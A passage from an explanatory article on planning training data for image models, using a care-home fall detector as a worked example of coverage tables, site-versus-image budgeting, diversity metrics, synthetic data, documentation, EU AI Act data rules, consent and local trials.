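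The data were tables of age, kidney function and similar measurements. With images, a measure of familiarity might depend mainly on the scanner or the background, and could rate two X-rays of equally sick patients very differently. Matching also fails if the new hospital has hardly any patients like those in the development data. A hospital that is about to use the model needs the unmatched score, because that score reflects the patients its doctors will treat. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend that such a hospital also report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar patients, to show which patients the model serves badly.

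## How to choose what data to collect

Held-out tests show where a model fails, but a team usually runs them after spending most of its budget on data. The team can prevent some failures by comparing its images with the expected conditions of use before training.

### The coverage table

Suppose a company is building a camera system that detects falls in care homes. The team first lists the conditions it expects, preferably with people who work in such homes, and estimates how much of the footage will come from each. It then counts the images and the separate people it has for each condition. With invented numbers, the result might be:

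| People | Setting | Camera | Share of expected use | Images | Separate people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Bedroom | Wall | 15% | 6,200 | 40 |
| Walking | Bedroom | Ceiling | 25% | 1,900 | 22 |
| Walking | Corridor | Wall | 20% | 9,500 | 55 |
| Walking | Corridor | Ceiling | 10% | 2,400 | 25 |
| In a wheelchair | Bedroom | Wall | 8% | 3,000 | 2 |
| In a wheelchair | Bedroom | Ceiling | 12% | 0 | 0 |
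| In a wheelchair | Corridor | Wall | 6% | 700 | 14 |
| In a wheelchair | Corridor | Ceiling | 4% | 150 | 9 |

The team also needs a minimum for each condition, say ten people. Five of the eight rows reach it, so coverage is 76%, their combined share of expected use. A minimum of 500 images would have given 84%, because the 3,000 images of wheelchair users in bedrooms would have counted even though they show only two people.

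The team should start with the empty row, which makes up 12% of expected use. If it mounts a wall camera and a ceiling camera in each new bedroom, the same visits also fill the row with two people, and coverage rises to 96%. (A team may also want to give extra weight to conditions where a missed fall would do the most harm.)

Data collectors need to count images separately for each label. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained models to find collapsed lungs in X-rays from two scanners at a Spanish hospital. The training set had about 43,000 images from each scanner, but 270 of the positive cases came from the Philips scanner and only 36 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. The model trained on both gave unusually low probabilities to the three positive test images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. A model trained only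 on Philips images did better on those three, although its training set had no images from that scanner. Three images are very few, but the researchers saw a similar separation between the scanners among the many healthy patients.

A fall detector could develop the same fault if all its footage from ceiling cameras showed actors falling in a laboratory. Each row therefore needs footage of both falls and ordinary activity.

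### Too many combinations

The table has only eight rows because each property has two values. With six groups of people, ten kinds of room and five camera positions, it would have 300 rows. Adding four levels of light and five kinds of activity would bring it to 6,000, and ten people per row would require 60,000 recordings. Even the consent-based benchmark described earlier, with nearly 2,000 people, had nine images or fewer in half of its groups.

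Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as diverse. They consider it implausible that any dataset could cover every kind of variety, and recommend choosing the properties that matter most for the task and explaining why others were left out. The values of each property also need definitions. For example, one dataset that claims varied weather has nine weather categories, while another has three.

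The team can collect fewer combinations by aiming to include every pair of values at least once, such as a wheelchair with a ceiling camera and a wheelchair with dim light. In the example, this takes at least 60 combinations because there are 60 pairs of group and room, and a well-planned schedule may not need many more. The experiment with car models and camera angles supports this approach because training on more combinations improved results on the missing ones. But a model could still fail on a wheelchair user under a ceiling camera in dim light, even if its training data included all three pairs. The team should collect such a combination directly if it is common or dangerous.

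### Dividing a budget between sites and images

Once a team knows which conditions it needs, it has to decide how many images to take at each site. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they divide interviews among villages. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, use a formula that they credit to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965):

best number of images per site = √[(site cost / image cost) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

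Here ρ is again the intraclass correlation of images from one site. The formula comes from multiplying the cost of an image by its contribution to the variance of an average. Write S for the cost of a site, c for the cost of an image and m for the number of images per site. Each image then costs c + S/m, including its share of the site cost, and the variance is proportional to 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Their product is

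c(1 − ρ) + Sρ + cρm + S(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula.

Suppose a new site costs $500, an image costs $0.50 and ρ is 0.05. The best number is √(1,000 × 19), or about 138. Each site then costs $569 in total, so $20,000 pays for 35 sites. The last column below uses the effective sample size from the section on images and sources:

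| Images per site | Sites | Total images | Worth in independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 50 | 38 | 1,900 | 551 |
| 138 | 35 | 4,830 | 615 |
| 500 | 26 | 13,000 | 501 |
| 7,000 | 5 | 35,000 | 100 |

Spending the same money on five sites buys seven times as many images, but they are worth about a sixth as much. Taking 50 images per site instead of 138 loses only about 10%, so the team doesn't need to hit the best number exactly.

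The team doesn't need to know ρ exactly either. If ρ is actually 0.2, the best number is 63 images per site, which would be worth 174 independent images. If the team had assumed 0.05 and taken 138 per site, it would get the equivalent of 170. Larger errors reduce efficiency more. In the rural part of the household survey in Laos that Pettersson and Sisouphanthong describe, interviewers visited 15 households per village. This design was 98% efficient if ρ was 0.05, but only 70% efficient if ρ was 0.25, in which case the best number was four households.

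The best number of images per camera is much higher than the best number of interviews per area because the ratio of costs is higher. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) lists eight countries where adding an area cost 10 to 52 times as much as adding an interview, and recommends about 20 women per area. In the camera example, the ratio is 1,000.

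Sites of one kind may differ from each other more than sites of another kind do. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, worked out how to divide clusters, such as schools, between the two arms of a trial. If the total variation is the same in both arms, the number of clusters in each should be proportional to √ρ, where ρ is the share of that variation that lies between clusters. The same calculation applies when a team gives equal weight to two kinds of site. If ρ is 0.1 among privately furnished homes and 0.01 among hospital wards built to one plan, about three quarters of the sites should be homes, but the images should be split almost evenly between homes and wards.

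These calculations minimize the uncertainty of an average, so they are only a guide for training, as is the effective sample size. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn that even in a survey, the best number differs between questions. The robot experiments are more direct evidence for choosing many sites, because models kept improving as the number of training environments grew to 32.

The budget also has to cover testing. If the team sets aside 29 of the 35 sites to show that the model fails at fewer than 10% of all sites, only six remain for training. A team with $20,000 will probably have to accept a weaker claim.

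### Measuring diversity

A coverage table includes only the properties that the team thought of. Several measures try to calculate diversity from the images themselves. One of them, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many completely dissimilar items a collection is worth. It starts with a table of similarities between all pairs of the n images, on a scale where identical images have a similarity of 1, and divides every entry by n. The score is

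exp(−[λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ])

where the λs are the eigenvalues of that table, which sum to 1. If the images form groups of identical pictures, with no similarity between groups, each nonzero λ is one group's share of the images. A thousand copies of one picture score 1, and two equal groups score 2. If one group has three quarters of the images and the other has a quarter, the score is about 1.75.

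The measure often rises with variety, as it should. In *emb-diversity* (2026), a test on text, it rose as the sample, fixed at 1,000 lines, included more kinds of writing. But *Measuring Diversity* (2024) showed that it can fall when two items become less alike and nothing else changes. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) found the same with only three points.

The bigger problem in practice is choosing how to measure similarity. For the full set of X-rays, Sourget and colleagues got a Vendi Score of 2.96 from raw pixels, 28.49 from the directions of edges and 5.24 from the features of a pre-trained network. The rankings changed as well. The following results use the network features:

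| Training images | Vendi Score | Distance from test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women only | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men only | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner only | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Philips images alone had a higher Vendi Score than the full set that contained them, but the model trained only on those images did much worse. The third column is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of the features in two collections. Its ranking of the training sets matched the AUC ranking better than the Vendi Score's did, though with five training sets this could easily be chance. It measures how close the training images are to the test images rather than how diverse they are, so a team can use it only if it already has images from where the model will be used.

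The AUCs in this table are a poor standard. The model trained on everything scored only 0.636 on one scanner's images and 0.525 on the other's. Ranking every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image, without looking at the lungs, would give about 0.73 on the pooled test set. Much of the apparent advantage of training on both scanners may therefore come from recognizing the scanner, as in the pneumonia study. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a model's performance as proof that the training data is diverse, because shortcuts like this can raise it. Nearly half of the datasets they reviewed relied on that kind of evidence.

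The Task2Vec diversity coefficient compares batches of images instead of single images. Each batch gets a list of numbers, which estimate how strongly a pre-trained network's output on that batch depends on each of the network's weights. The coefficient is the average distance between the lists for different batches.

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025) calculated the diversity coefficient for 12 image datasets and found that it accounted for 15% to 42% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the training method. They did not control for dataset size. They argue that the coefficient doesn't depend on size, but the more diverse datasets may also have been larger, which could have raised accuracy. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, scored 0.159 and a dataset of bird photographs scored 0.120, but that comparison doesn't help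 a team that wants to recognize birds at new sites.

These measures can help a team compare two versions of its own dataset or find a batch of near-duplicates, but they can't show that wheelchair users are missing. Zhao and colleagues want dataset makers to define the kind of diversity they claim and then check for it. Counting the people in each condition is a more direct check than a general score.

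### Substitutes for new sites

Augmentation, meaning artificial changes to existing images, costs almost nothing. It works when a simple operation imitates the change expected in deployment. In the 2026 studies described earlier, altering the frequency content of tissue slides raised accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals, but adding imagined camera views barely improved the robot arm's performance. A team can darken its bedroom footage to imitate evening, but simple edits can't make footage of a walking resident resemble footage of a wheelchair user.

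Synthetic images can fill that gap, because a graphics program can put a wheelchair under a ceiling camera in any light. Zhao and colleagues note that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect a model. Rendering the same three virtual people a thousand times also doesn't add any new people to the data. The 2026 experiments with rendered cows suggest that synthetic images are most useful when a team has no real ones, since on one set of real cattle their benefit almost disappeared after further training on real photographs. Synthetic images should have a separate column in the coverage table, and the team still needs real test images for every condition it fills with synthetic ones.

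Choosing which images to label saves labelling costs but not site costs. In the $20,000 example, the images cost $2,415 and the sites $17,500, so labelling half as many images would pay for only two more sites. If an expert charges $20 per image, the best plan changes to 21 sites with 22 images each, and careful selection is worth more because the images' share of the budget rises from 12% to 46%.

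A common method is to label the images about which a model is least certain, but this misses confident errors, such as a deer detector's mistakes about fences. Choosing images that differ from those already labelled catches some of these errors, and it worked better than ordinary training in the experiments with rotated and blurred pictures. Any such method is worth using only if it beats random choice, which can be hard. In the 2026 study of British wildlife, training on a random tenth of the images gave practically the same score as training on all of them. The team should also label a random sample for testing, because deliberately chosen images give a distorted error rate.

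Tuning on local data adapts a model to the site where it will be used, including how graders there score images. Refitting thresholds on 200 local images, as in the eye study, is less risky than retraining the whole network, which lowered accuracy at the camera traps. But tuning has to be repeated at every site. At $0.50 an image, 200 labels cost $100, so a company with 200 customers would spend as much on tuning as on the entire collection above. Tuning is the best choice when a system will run at a few permanent sites, but it is a poor choice for a product that has to work on the day it arrives.

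### Recording what a dataset contains

A team can fill in a coverage table only if it recorded the details when it took the images. Zhao and colleagues' review included 21 datasets of newly recorded real-world data, and 13 of these lacked information on where, when and by whom the data was recorded. About three quarters of all the datasets in the review came with no discussion of the limitations of their collection method. Hiring outside companies to collect data can make this worse, because the team may never learn how those companies recruited people or which images they rejected.

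For the fall detector, useful records include a code for each person and building, the camera's model, height and angle, the time and lighting, and the rule annotators used to decide what counts as a fall. Without the codes, a team can't ensure that no person appears in both the training and test sets. A broad category, such as a scanner's manufacturer, may hide differences between images. The trainee radiologist whom Sourget and colleagues interviewed named the scanner as the main source of variety in X-rays, partly because manufacturers process images differently. The Spanish dataset records the manufacturer but not the processing method.

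*MS-DKC* (Khan, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that records how a medical dataset's images were made, the shape of the structures in them, the quality of the labels and the risks in use, and links these records to expected errors. One example dataset has only 20 training images of the retina, in which the blood vessels are thin and branching, so the card recommends a model that preserves fine detail and a test for broken vessels. The paper uses the card mainly to choose a model's design, but a list of likely failures would also help a team decide what data to collect.

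### Legal requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. Providers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

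These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards, among other problems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification and safety components for robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

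The article doesn't specify how many sites or people are enough. According to *Recital 122*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should be presumed to meet the relevant data requirement if they trained and tested the system on data reflecting its intended setting. A coverage table with separate sources would be reasonable evidence of that, but 35,000 images from five sites might not be.

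### Consent, privacy and rare events

Some rows of a coverage table stay empty because people refuse to be filmed. If half of the residents who walk unaided agree but only a fifth of wheelchair users do, the team has to ask 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second to get ten from each. People who agree may also be healthier or have tidier rooms than those who refuse. If someone later withdraws consent, the team has to find and delete that person's images, which is another reason to label each image with a code for the person in it.

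Blurring faces protects privacy and may do little harm to a fall detector. But blurring them only in the training images creates a distribution shift, so the team should process training and live images in the same way. Checking for unequal performance can require sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 regulation allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

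Footage of rare events is scarce even when everyone consents. If one frame in 10,000 shows a fall, a random sample of 4,830 frames has about a 62% chance of including none. The team can search incident reports for real falls or pay actors to stage them, though a young actor landing on a mat may fall differently from a frail resident. Either approach makes falls far more common in the training data than in use, so the team should set the alarm threshold on ordinary, continuous footage.

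### Local trials

Before staff rely on the system, it can run in a few homes, recording its alarms without sending them. The team then compares the alarms with incident reports and, since staff may not know about every fall, with a random sample of footage. The team should set the alarm threshold on the first part of the trial and measure performance on the rest.

False alarms show up quickly. If 40 cameras produce ten a day, a week is enough to see that staff will start ignoring them. Missed falls take much longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the system detects more than 90% of falls, it has to detect 29 out of 29. At two falls a month per home, that many falls would take more than 14 months in one home and about six weeks across ten. Testing in ten homes also gives better evidence of how the system will perform in new homes, because 29 falls in one building may involve the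 same few residents and cameras.

A silent trial can't show how people will use the system. In the Thai eye clinics, nurses had to deal with rejected photographs and referrals that an accuracy test would not have included. The next stage is to send real alarms in a few homes while staff continue their usual checks, and to measure how long staff take to respond and how often they switch the system off. The team should decide beforehand which results would stop the rollout. The trial should include at least one home that differs from those in the training data, such as an old building with low ceilings, because using only the company's most cooperative and familiar homes would repeat the bias of its original data collection.
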